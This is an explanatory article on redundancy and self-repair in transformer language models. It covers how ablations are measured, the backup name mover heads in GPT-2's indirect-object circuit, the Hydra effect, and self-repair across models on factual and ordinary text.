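# Redundancy, parallel pathways and self-repair inside language models

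## What does it mean for parts of a language model to be redundant?

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which computations a trained network performs, often by disabling one part of it and measuring how its predictions change. The damage is often smaller than the part's apparent contribution. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled single attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model and found that a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer, making up for some of the loss.

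The word "redundant" covers several different arrangements in a language model. Two parts may do the same job at the same time, or one may do very little until the other is removed. A model may also reach an answer by separate routes, or have parameters that hardly affect anything it does. These arrangements bear in different ways on the wider dispute over whether language models work by general procedures or by many overlapping rules of thumb. Telling them apart requires measuring what each part contributes and how much of that contribution the rest of the model compensates for when the part is removed.

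### A prediction as a sum

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is a few hundred long in small models and tens of thousands long in large ones. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector, so each token position carries a running total. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this total the residual stream. The stream does no processing of its own. All the layers pass information through it, and whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

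Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention head moves information between positions. It gives every earlier token a weight, mixes information from those tokens in proportion to the weights, and adds the mixture to the residual stream at the current position. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and their outputs add up. An MLP works on one position at a time. It usually has thousands of neurons, each of which computes a number from the stream, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the stream. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use "component" for anything that adds its output to the residual stream, whether a whole attention layer, one head, an MLP layer or a single neuron.

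After the last layer, the model rescales the stream to a standard size and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Adding the same constant to every logit therefore doesn't change the probabilities, and researchers usually subtract the average logit before they compare runs. If one token's logit falls by 0.5 while the others stay the same, its odds relative to any other token fall to about 61% of their previous value, compared with about 82% for a fall of 0.2.

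The final stream is a sum, and multiplying by a matrix preserves sums, so each logit is a sum as well. Let C₁ to Cₙ stand for what the components added at the last position, and let w be the direction in the stream that raises the score of the correct next token. Then

logit = w·C₁ + w·C₂ + … + w·Cₙ + a constant

where w·C measures how far the output C points along w. Each term is one component's direct effect. A head with a direct effect of 0.5 has added half a logit to the correct answer by itself, and a head with a direct effect of −0.3 has pushed against it.

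This decomposition has two limits. First, the rescaling step divides the stream by a factor that depends on the size of the whole stream, so the terms add up correctly only if we fix that factor at its value in the run being studied. Second, the direct effect omits a component's effect on later components. A head may add nothing directly to the answer's logit and still be indispensable because later heads use what it wrote. At any position other than the last, a component has no direct effect, because its output reaches the prediction only if an attention head carries it across.

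### Switching a component off

To find out what depends on a component, researchers ablate it, meaning they overwrite its output during a run and let the computation continue. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares the method with lesion studies in neuroscience, where researchers take a deficit in behaviour after damage to a brain region as evidence that the region took part in that behaviour. But an ablation always replaces the output with something. Even adding nothing to the stream is the same as adding a vector of zeros, and the later layers may never have received such a stream because they were trained with the component in place.

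The three usual replacements can be illustrated with a sentence that GPT-2 Small completes with "John": "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". Zero ablation of a head replaces its output on this sentence with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a set of reference sentences. Resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on another sentence, drawn at random. In a common variant, the other sentence is a close match with different names, so the ablation removes information about who is who but preserves the rest of the grammar.

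These choices remove different things. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average and its variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both, whereas mean ablation removes only the variation, which contains anything specific to the input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is not inherently a neutral value for a component. If a head adds roughly the same vector on every input, later layers may rely on that vector much as they would on a constant, and zero ablation removes it. Resampling keeps the output within the head's normal range, but a single draw is noisy, so McGrath and colleagues drew replacements from 15 other prompts.

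*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that replacing a component's output can do harm: deletion, which removes information about the current input, and spoofing, which inserts false information. Spoofing leads the rest of the model to treat the input as a different one, or to process a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Only the harm from deletion reflects what the component was contributing. To estimate how much of the usual damage comes from spoofing, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement that harms the model least. Such a constant carries no information about the input, so any extra harm from zeros, means or resampled values must come from the false information they insert. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, the least harmful constant caused, for the median component, 11.1% of the damage caused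 by zero ablation, 33.0% of that caused by mean ablation and 17.7% of that caused by resampling.

By that estimate, most of the effect a standard ablation measures on this task is an artefact of the replacement. The choice of replacement can also reverse a conclusion. In one experiment in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), zero ablation and resampling led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons. A claim that a model "survives" the loss of a head means little unless we know what replaced the head.

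### Direct, indirect and total effect

After choosing a replacement, we can still run the rest of the model in different ways, and each measures something different. McGrath and colleagues take their definitions from the study of causation. Let Y be the logit of the chosen token in the undisturbed run, and suppose the ablation changes one component's output from z to z′.

- Total effect = (logit when the component outputs z′ and all later components respond) − Y
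- Direct effect of the change = (logit when the component outputs z′ and every other component keeps its undisturbed output) − Y
- Indirect effect = (logit when the component keeps its output z and the other components take their ablation values) − Y

An ordinary ablation measures the total effect. The direct effect of the change is how much the swap changes the component's own term in the sum, w·z′ − w·z. For zero ablation, this is the old direct effect, w·z, with its sign reversed, since removing a contribution of 0.5 changes the logit by −0.5.

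In a test of factual recall, McGrath and colleagues found that for most layers and most prompts, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the direct effect, meaning that the logit fell by less than the layer had been contributing. It had been natural to expect a total effect at least as large as the direct one, because removing a layer may also deprive later layers of something they use. Given this result, *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) treats a component's share of the logit as a likely overestimate of how far the logit would fall if the component were removed.

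### Measuring self-repair

The gap between the two figures is the quantity that Rushing and Nanda call self-repair:

self-repair = (change in the logit) − (change in the component's direct effect)

In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit. Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on an unrelated text, so its direct effect drops close to zero, a change of about −0.5. But the logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which means the rest of the model restored 0.3 of the 0.5 that the head had supplied.

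Other outcomes for the same head show how to interpret the measure's sign and size. Only the row with a fall of 0.2 comes from Rushing and Nanda; the other rows apply their formula to invented values.

| Change in the logit after ablation | Self-repair | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | Nothing compensates |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial compensation |
| 0 | 0.5 | Full compensation |
| +0.1 | 0.6 | Overcorrection: the model does better without the head |
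| −0.9 | −0.4 | Later components also perform worse |

Rushing and Nanda would call the last row downstream breakage, not repair. For a head whose direct effect was originally negative, the expected signs reverse, so removing the head should raise the logit and compensation by later components should lower it again.

Since the logit is a sum, subtracting the ablated head's own change from the total change in the logit leaves the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLP layers, plus the effect of any change in the final rescaling. Self-repair is the total of these remaining changes, some of which may have opposite signs. Nothing in this calculation requires the model to detect damage and repair it, although the name suggests that it does, and Rushing and Nanda write that they at first assumed something similar.

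Different mechanisms can also produce the same self-repair figure. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a toy system in which a component x passes on an input u, and the output is y = x + f, where f is whatever a later component adds. Suppose first that f is always −x. The later component cancels the earlier one, which interpretability researchers call erasure, and the output is zero both before and after x is set to zero. Now suppose that f is zero while x works normally and becomes u when x is ablated. The output is then u both before and after the ablation. In both systems the ablation removes a direct effect of size u and leaves the output unchanged, so the formula gives a self-repair of u, even though the later component stopped subtracting in the first system and started adding in the second.

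### Duplicates, backups, routes and spare weights

Duplicates are components that make the same contribution in the same undisturbed run. They need not produce any self-repair. Suppose that two heads each add 0.5 to the correct token's logit and neither affects the other. Ablating one lowers the logit by exactly 0.5, the head's full direct effect, so the formula gives zero self-repair. The model may still answer correctly if the correct token was ahead by more than 0.5, so a test that counts only right and wrong answers would not detect the drop.

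Duplicates hide each other's effects more completely when a later component needs only one of them. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes a hypothetical component C that becomes active if A or B is active. Disabling only A or only B leaves C active, so a researcher who tests components one at a time will conclude that neither matters. If C needs both A and B, the same test detects each of them.

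A backup, by contrast, contributes little while the model is intact. A backup head's direct effect on a task grows when someone ablates the heads that normally perform it. When the component whose effect grows is a later attention layer, McGrath and colleagues call this the Hydra effect. Someone who observed only the intact model could list its duplicates but would miss its backups, because their contribution appears only after an intervention. McGrath and colleagues note that the model never undergoes this intervention in ordinary use.

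Parallel routes are chains of computation, usually several layers long, that run side by side to one answer. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) distinguishes routes that must combine to produce an answer from routes that each suffice. It cites an account of how Anthropic's model Claude adds 36 and 59, in which one pathway estimates that the sum is somewhere near 92 and another works out that it ends in 5. The model needs both to get 95, so neither pathway is spare. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding on Llama-2 7B that is closer to real duplication. While the model reasons step by step, several pathways write the answer into the residual stream at once, each drawing on a different part of the text, such as the question or the worked examples.

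It is harder to tell from a search for circuits whether routes run in parallel. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that researchers claim is enough to carry out some behaviour. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), which Queloz and Beckmann cite, searched GPT-2 for a small circuit that could perform a task with every other connection masked, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. Twenty searches found several circuits with little overlap. Each can perform the task when the rest of the model is masked, but this does not show whether the intact model runs them as separate routes, because masking changes the conditions under which the remaining parts work.

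A network has weight redundancy if one can delete (prune) many of its parameters with little measured loss. Rushing and Nanda treat this as related to self-repair, which they suggest may help explain why removing single attention heads often does so little harm. But a weight can also be dispensable because nothing in the test depended on it, in which case no other part is compensating for its removal.

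A model can have any of these properties without the others. The two pathways for 36 + 59 run in parallel, and neither is a backup for the other. A backup head does not duplicate another head in the undisturbed run, and its weights are not strictly spare if the model relies on them once another head is gone. Makou and colleagues found that differently shaped circuits can carry out the same computation. They similarly distinguish this finding from compensation, which occurs only after an intervention, and from the fact that many different settings of a network's parameters can produce equal performance.

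### Heuristics or one algorithm

A heuristic is a rule that gives a right or helpful answer on a limited class of inputs. Examples are "after 'Barack', raise the score of 'Obama'" and a rule that handles only sums between 90 and 100. A unified algorithm is one procedure that uses the same intermediate quantities across the whole range of a task. For example, the schoolbook method of adding and carrying works for every pair of whole numbers. Redundancy raises the question of whether a model whose parts can compensate for one another must be an ensemble of overlapping heuristics, or whether a model that runs a unified algorithm could behave the same way under ablation.

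Transformers add together the outputs of their components, which gives the view of them as ensembles some initial appeal. Elhage and colleagues made this view precise for transformers with a single layer of attention heads and no MLPs. They showed that such a model is equivalent to an ensemble of simple predictors, one that guesses the next token from the current one and others that adjust the guess according to one earlier token. Each head adds its adjustments independently. In models with more layers, heads are no longer independent because later ones read what earlier ones wrote, and the fact that their outputs are summed no longer tells us what kind of computation produced them.

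The two views seem to predict different damage. If a model is an ensemble of heuristics, removing one should cause errors on only some of the inputs it covered, because other rules may reach the same answer. Performance should decline gradually as more rules are removed. If the model runs a unified algorithm, every input passes through the same steps, so losing one step should cause errors across the whole task. Compensation therefore looks like evidence for heuristics, but each prediction depends on a further assumption. The first assumes that the heuristics overlap, since without overlap the loss of any rule would cause errors. The second assumes that the model contains only one copy of the algorithm, with no backup for any step.

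Researchers have described addition in Llama 3 family models in both ways. Queloz and Beckmann cite one study that found a collection of arithmetic heuristics, each active only over a limited range of numbers. The other study they cite traced sums of plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours to one shared circuit of 28 neurons in a single layer.

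## How were backup heads discovered?

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found the first known case of self-repair in a language model while studying something else. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, they wanted to explain how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, predicts the last word of a sentence about two people when one gives something to the other. One example begins "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

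The right completion is "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification because the person who receives something is the indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured performance by the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the other name. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

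### A three-step procedure and its heads

Three steps are enough to solve the task:

1. Find all the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the remaining name (Mary).

Wang and colleagues claimed that a circuit of 26 attention heads carries out these steps. They found it by working backwards from the logits with path patching. They ran the model on a sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names, then replaced one head's output in the first run with its output from the second. All other heads kept their original outputs, so the change could reach the logits only directly or through MLPs. The measured effect is therefore slightly broader than a strictly direct effect.

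Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 raised the logit difference the most. (Head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.) At the last word, "to", they attend mostly to "Mary", and they raise the logit of whichever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues called them name mover heads. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five tokens with the highest logits in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024), which classifies heads from their weights, also identified all three as name copiers. Heads 10.7 and 11.10, which Wang and colleagues called negative name movers, lower the logit of the name they attend to.

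Since a name mover copies any name it attends to, something must direct its attention away from "John". Four S-inhibition heads do this (S stands for the subject, John). They attend from "to" to the second "John" and write information that reduces the name movers' attention to "John". Part of the information concerns which name is repeated, and part concerns where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues separated the two by giving the S-inhibition heads outputs from sentences in which one or both were different. The resulting logit difference was roughly

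2.31 × position + 0.99 × identity

Here position is 1 if the position information is correct and −1 if it is reversed. Identity is 1 if the name information is correct, −1 if it is reversed and 0 if it concerns an unrelated name. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as identity.

The S-inhibition heads get the position of the first "John" from heads that operate at the second "John", rather than by attending to the first "John" themselves. Even in the undamaged model, two groups of heads supply this position. Duplicate token heads attend directly from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads attend to "went", the word after the first "John", which they can find because previous token heads have already recorded there that the preceding word was "John". When Wang and colleagues altered the position information in both groups, the drop in logit difference was at least 88%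 as large as when they altered the S-inhibition heads directly.

The duplicate token heads and the induction heads are redundant in the intact model, but neither group can make up for the loss of the other. In runs that kept only the circuit's heads, the logit difference was about 3.1. It fell to 0.60 without the duplicate token heads and to 0.97 without the induction heads.

| Group | Heads | What they do |
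|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Record at "went" that "John" came before it |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Attend from the second "John" to "went" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Reduce the name movers' attention to "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy the name they attend to |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
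| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Help to supply the answer once the name movers are gone |

The three-step procedure gives no answer when both names are repeated. If a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" comes in between, step 2 discards both names. On such passages the mean logit difference fell to 1.23, and GPT-2 small gave the wrong name the higher logit 23% of the time. An extra mention of John instead of Mary did not reduce performance. The model depends on repetition, as the circuit implies, but it must also use some other information, because it still usually favoured the right name when both were repeated.

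### Removing the name movers

Most groups in the circuit contain several heads with similar functions. To check whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated all three known ones at once. They used mean ablation, averaging over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names.

To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%, to about 3.4, so the odds in favour of "Mary" were still about 29 to 1. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on their own sentences in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, a study of how to find heads that matter only after others are gone. Removing the three name movers changed the logit difference by 0.28, or about 11% of the original 2.57.

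Wang and colleagues then repeated the path patching in the damaged model to see which heads now produced the answer. Heads that had added a little to the logit difference before the ablation now contributed the most to it. The negative name movers also suppressed "Mary" less than before, and one of them, head 10.7, now raised the logit difference. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues later explained this in *Copy Suppression* (2023) by showing that negative heads respond to names that earlier heads have promoted.

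Some of the new contributors were S-inhibition heads. From the rest, Wang and colleagues kept the eight whose effect on the logit difference was above 2%, a cutoff they call arbitrary, and named them backup name mover heads. In the intact model, four of these (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behave much like name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and copy both. Head 11.2 favours the first "John", and 9.7 attends to the second.

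Each backup head contributes little. Wang and colleagues removed the name movers from the isolated circuit and then removed six of the backups one after another. Removing head 11.2 lowered the logit difference the most, by 0.42, even though that head favours "John" in the intact model. Heads 9.0 and 11.9 accounted for only 0.04 each, in tests where the negative heads were also removed.

The 2% threshold applied to a head's effect after the ablation, whether or not that effect had grown, so some of the eight may have been contributing at the same level all along. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as 9.6 and 9.9, and 10.0 is in a later layer, so ablating those three heads cannot change the input to 9.0 and 9.7. The outputs of 9.0 and 9.7 cannot have changed either, though later MLPs may have processed those outputs differently. For this reason, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) left the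 two heads out of a new test of the circuit in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. When they altered the outputs of 9.6 and 9.9, heads 10.1 and 10.6 showed no response distinguishable from zero, but the other four backups did respond.

### Testing whether the circuit is the right one

The backup heads showed that a circuit can account for the intact model's answers and still omit heads that the model uses when others are removed. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and F(X) the mean logit difference when only the parts in X keep their normal outputs. The MLPs are never ablated.

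- Faithfulness: the gap between F(M) and F(C) is small.
- Completeness: for every set K of heads in the circuit, the gap between F(M without K) and F(C without K) is small.
- Minimality: for every head v in the circuit, there is some set K such that removing v after K makes a large difference to F(C without K).

Faithfulness measures only how well the circuit alone does the task compared with the full model. The 26-head circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the model's, or 87% of it. But a simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backups and no negative heads, had a gap of only 0.1, so a circuit could score well on faithfulness without including any backups.

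Completeness requires the circuit to keep behaving like the full model when the same heads are removed from both. Wang and colleagues show why this matters with the example of a model that runs two identical circuits and gives the right answer if either one works. A researcher who found only the first circuit would have a perfectly faithful account. Removing that circuit from both the account and the model would expose the error, because the account would have nothing left while the model would still give the right answer using the second circuit.

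The 13-head circuit fails in this way because, without its name movers, it has no heads left that copy names to the output, whereas the full model loses only 5% of its logit difference. Adding the eight backups fixes this mismatch, but the larger circuit must then match the model when any combination of name movers, backups and other heads is missing. Another backup might appear only after the known ones are removed. Tests on single heads can't rule this out, because the effects aren't additive. Gong and colleagues found that removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

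Checking every subset is also impractical, since 26 heads have about 67 million of them. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole groups of heads, and subsets they built one head at a time, choosing heads whose removal made a large difference. The random subsets and whole groups produced small gaps. The built-up subsets produced gaps as large as 3.09, which is 87% of the intact model's logit difference. The 13-head circuit did about as badly on this test. One of the built-up subsets contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. Wang and colleagues could learn little from such mixtures about what their circuit was missing.

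The role of the MLPs is another gap in the account. Ablating any single MLP layer after the first had little effect, but ablating all of them together reduced the logit difference to −1.1, meaning the model gave the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one.

The minimality criterion tests for the opposite mistake, including heads that do nothing. Backups complicate this test too, because they can look useless while the name movers are working. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the name movers first. With a suitable set of other heads removed first, removing any head in the circuit changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. But the criterion ignores the direction of the change. Once 9.9 and 10.0 were gone, removing the third name mover, 9.6, raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, and this counted in favour of including it.

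### Are backup heads spares?

Wang and colleagues guessed that the compensation came from dropout, a training technique that randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero at each step. A model that has to make good predictions while parts of it are missing may learn not to depend on any one part. They did not test this hypothesis. In the forum discussion *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo*, one commenter reported signs of weaker compensation in a model that participants thought had been trained without dropout.

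The study also gives a reason to doubt that the backups exist mainly as insurance. In a footnote, Wang and colleagues say that training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, and that parts are more likely to look redundant when researchers study only a narrow slice of what a model does. Two heads may do different things in ordinary text but look interchangeable on sentences about Mary and John. Most of the name movers and backups, for example, also helped predict the next token in repeated sequences of random tokens, where there was no indirect object to find.

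Rushing and Nanda later looked at a wider range of text and found cases in which the backup heads moved names with nothing ablated. When they gave the backups the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to move names too. This suggests that both groups respond to a similar cue, and that on Wang and colleagues' sentences the earlier heads usually act on it first. Rushing and Nanda do not report how often the backups move names in ordinary text. But a head that does so in an undamaged model is already useful, so training could have produced it without needing to prepare for the loss of other heads.

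## How common is self-repair, and how complete is it?

The backup name movers were found in one small model on one kind of sentence, so they could have been specific to either. Two later studies looked for compensation more widely. McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers of a larger model during factual recall, and Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in several models on ordinary text. Both studies found that later parts of a model often restore some of what an ablation removes. The effect was fairly regular for layers on factual prompts but very irregular for single heads on ordinary text.

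### Whole layers on factual prompts

McGrath and colleagues studied a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. Their prompts came from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements originally meant to test methods of editing a model's knowledge. Each prompt gives a subject and a relation and stops before the answer, as in "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which should be completed with "baseball". For each of the 1,209 prompts, they resample-ablated every attention and MLP layer, one at a time, and measured the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first.

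For most layers and prompts, ablating a layer lowered the logit by less than the layer's direct effect, because later layers changed in a way that favored the answer. This was surprising because the later layers had been trained with the missing output in their input, so removing it should have made them work less well and lowered the logit further. Except late in the network, a layer's direct effect was a poor predictor of how much ablating it lowered the logit.

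McGrath and colleagues located the difference by comparing each later layer's direct effect before and after an ablation. In one example, after they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 added much more to the answer's logit. The other attention layers hardly changed. Many later MLP layers lowered that logit in the intact run and lowered it less after the ablation. The compensation for that ablation is the sum of these changes.

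For each attention layer, they then fitted a straight line relating the compensation to the layer's direct effect across the prompts. The variance explained by the line measures how closely the compensation follows the direct effect from prompt to prompt. The slope is the number of logits that later layers restore for each logit removed. Compensation can follow the direct effect exactly and still be incomplete. If a layer contributes 1, 2 and 3 logits on three prompts and later layers restore 0.7, 1.4 and 2.1, the line explains 100% of the variance, but the slope is only 0.7.

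The variance explained peaked at layer 23, where the layer's contribution on a prompt accounted for 92% of the variation in how much the later layers restored. The slope was below one at every layer past layer 13, so the compensation was incomplete. McGrath and colleagues estimated that it restored about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers, where it was strongest. At that rate, removing a layer that contributed 2 logits would lower the answer's logit by only 0.6. If the other logits stayed the same, the answer's odds relative to any other token would fall to about 55% of their previous value, compared with 14% without compensation.

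The relationship was weak near both ends of the network. Early layers had almost no direct effect, yet ablating them did a lot of damage, presumably because so much later computation builds on their output. The last layers have few layers after them to compensate. When earlier layers were ablated, the compensation came mostly from attention layers, which is the Hydra effect, but when layer 23 was ablated, almost all of it came from MLP layers erasing less. The 92% figure therefore doesn't measure how well one attention layer takes over from another.

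Wang and colleagues guessed that GPT-2 small had learned to compensate because it was trained with dropout. McGrath and colleagues found that a model trained without any form of dropout also compensated, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair. Dropout may still have strengthened the backups in GPT-2 small, but testing that would require models that differ only in whether they were trained with it.

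### Single heads on ordinary text

Factual prompts are a narrow sample of what a language model does, and ablating an attention layer removes many heads at once. Rushing and Nanda tested whether single heads show the same pattern on the kind of text models are trained on. They ran 1 million tokens of The Pile, a large text collection, through Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter model trained on it. They resample-ablated each head in turn and measured the logit of the token that came next in the text. They used the same number of tokens for the other Pythia models and for GPT-2 Small and Medium, and fewer for other models such as Llama-7B.

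For many heads in Pythia-1B, including some in the last layer, ablating the head lowered the logit by less than the head's direct effect, on average. Attention and the MLP run in parallel in each layer of this model, so only the final rescaling of the residual stream comes after the last layer's heads. That rescaling must account for the gap in the last layer.

An average over a million tokens can obscure self-repair, because a typical head adds much to the right answer on only a small fraction of them, and on most of the rest later components have little to restore. Rushing and Nanda therefore ranked the tokens by each head's direct effect and averaged over the top 2%, which is 20,000 tokens per head in the million-token runs. Many heads in the later layers of the models showed self-repair on these tokens. But when a head's direct effect is this large, other components are probably raising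 the same answer. Rushing and Nanda expect that agreement to increase the share of self-repair that comes from rescaling, so the averages may be higher than they would be on ordinary tokens.

"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" describes self-repair on general text as "imperfect" and "noisy". It is imperfect because later components do not, on average, restore a head's whole direct effect, so ablating the head still causes a small but noticeable drop in the logit. This agrees with the slope below one that McGrath and colleagues found for whole layers.

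Self-repair is noisy because the amount restored varies greatly between heads, and between tokens for the same head. Rushing and Nanda illustrate this with four hand-picked heads in Pythia-410M, each ablated on 5,000 tokens. Heads 22.11 and 20.6 showed self-repair on average, but the results for individual tokens were widely scattered. Across the models, self-repair was often far smaller than the head's direct effect, and sometimes far larger. When it is larger, the model overcorrects, whereas a mechanism that only replaced what was missing would stop at the original level.

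The other two heads, 23.1 and 20.14, showed no clear correlation between the direct effect and the change in the logit. These quantities would match if nothing compensated. If later components compensated fully, the logit would hardly change however much the head had contributed, so there would be no correlation. A head with a negligible direct effect would also show no correlation, but head 20.14 has substantial direct effects. Rushing and Nanda therefore suggest that later components may restore almost all of its contribution. Compensation that varied enough from token to token could also produce this result.

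Rushing and Nanda give no overall percentage for how much a model restores. The obvious measure, self-repair divided by direct effect, becomes meaningless when the direct effect is close to zero. If a head adds 0.02 to a logit and later changes add 0.3 after the ablation, the measure gives a restoration of 1,500%. A few such tokens can dominate an average. For self-repair due to rescaling, they do estimate a fraction, but only after capping the value for every token between 0 and 100%. They also say that their data immediately rule out a simple rule such as 70% restoration for all late heads. The 70% that McGrath and colleagues found is an estimate for layers in one model on one kind of prompt.

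The name mover experiments suggest that compensation can be more complete on narrower tasks. Gong and colleagues found that removing the three name movers roughly tripled the combined direct contribution of the eight backups, from 0.57 to 1.68, which is why the logit difference fell so little. When they repeated the ablation with the backups held at their outputs from the intact run, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. This was only about half of the backups' gain, perhaps because other components compensated in turn.

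### Possible exceptions

Rushing and Nanda note that previous token heads and induction heads do not seem to benefit from self-repair, though they call this evidence anecdotal and give no measurements. Previous token heads record at each position what came just before it, and induction heads use that record to continue a repeated sequence. Rushing and Nanda suggest that a model may need these basic operations on every kind of text and so dedicate particular heads to them.

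Self-repair may seem absent for previous token heads partly because of how researchers measure it. These heads matter mainly because later heads use their output. Suppose a previous token head has no direct effect on the answer, and ablating it lowers the logit by 0.8 because the induction heads lose their input. The standard formula then gives a self-repair of −0.8, which counts as downstream breakage. Another head might have supplied some of the missing information and prevented an even larger fall, but the formula would not show it. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that measuring only how much of the direct effect is restored is a strong limitation of their work.

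Induction heads do raise the logit of the token they copy, so the formula suits them better. Gong and colleagues found some evidence that other heads can compensate for them. They ablated sets of heads with known roles, including induction heads, then held each remaining head at its output from the intact model. Any further fall in performance measures how much that head had been compensating. They compared these measurements with a separate score for how much each head's importance grew after the ablation. The two correlated only weakly, but positively, for all four kinds of heads they tested, with an average rank correlation of 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match.

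They also tried to complete induction circuits in eight models other than GPT-2, from six architecture families. In all eight, adding the induction heads their method selected worked better than adding the same number of random heads. In five, it also worked better than adding the model's next strongest induction heads. Induction therefore doesn't always depend on one irreplaceable set of heads. But the extra heads might be duplicates that were already active, and these comparisons don't measure what share of a lost head's effect the model restores.

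Animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things, may be a different kind of exception. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes circuits for this distinction in four models. After removing each circuit's connections, the researchers searched the rest of the model again and found no compact circuit that could do the task to any meaningful degree. They also ran a narrower version of the test, removing only the 20 most necessary connections. The main result suggests that these models have no second animacy circuit of similar strength, at least none that the same search method can find. Compensation spread thinly over many components could still exist. Removing a whole circuit is also a much harsher test than removing one head, since it may remove the backups along with the parts they back up.

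### Larger and newer models

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in models of different sizes and families, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-7B. They did not establish whether self-repair is more complete in larger models. Few studies have since made comparable measurements in larger or newer models, and several of the closest measure something slightly different.

Ahmad and colleagues tested how four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, judged factual statements as true or false. In each model, they identified one or two neurons that strongly supported the right verdict. They then gave these neurons the values they would take on a matching statement of the opposite kind, such as a false statement in place of a true one. The models' overall margin in favour of the right verdict fell by between 53% and 57%. Changing one or two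 neurons therefore had a large effect, even though every later component could still respond to the change. The loss should be smaller if the neurons' signal is simply removed, because reversing a signal is a stronger disturbance.

Ahmad and colleagues then examined 81 later neurons and similarly small parts of the four models. Of these, 68 changed their contribution in proportion to the disturbance, with 52 working against it and 16 adding to it. The models responded the same way before instruction tuning, so the tuning did not create the effect. The 81 were chosen because their outputs promote or suppress words connected with truth and falsehood, so the counts don't measure how common compensation is in the models as a whole. They also don't measure how much of the loss it restored.

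Model families may differ in how much their layers oppose one another even when no component has been removed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream, using about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers typically scored between −0.15 and −0.3, mostly in the first two-thirds of the network, which means each of those layers partly reversed what the previous one had added. Further tests showed that a layer reverses more when the previous layer's contribution is stronger.

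Ablating one of these layers should therefore also remove some of the reversal that follows it. If the reversed part affects the answer, this would be measured as self-repair. But Patrawala and colleagues found no systematic reversal between neighbouring layers in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. Researchers first saw self-repair in GPT-2, so it can evidently occur without such reversal. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout may explain why GPT-2 and Phi lack the pattern, which is roughly the opposite of the role that Wang and colleagues proposed for dropout.

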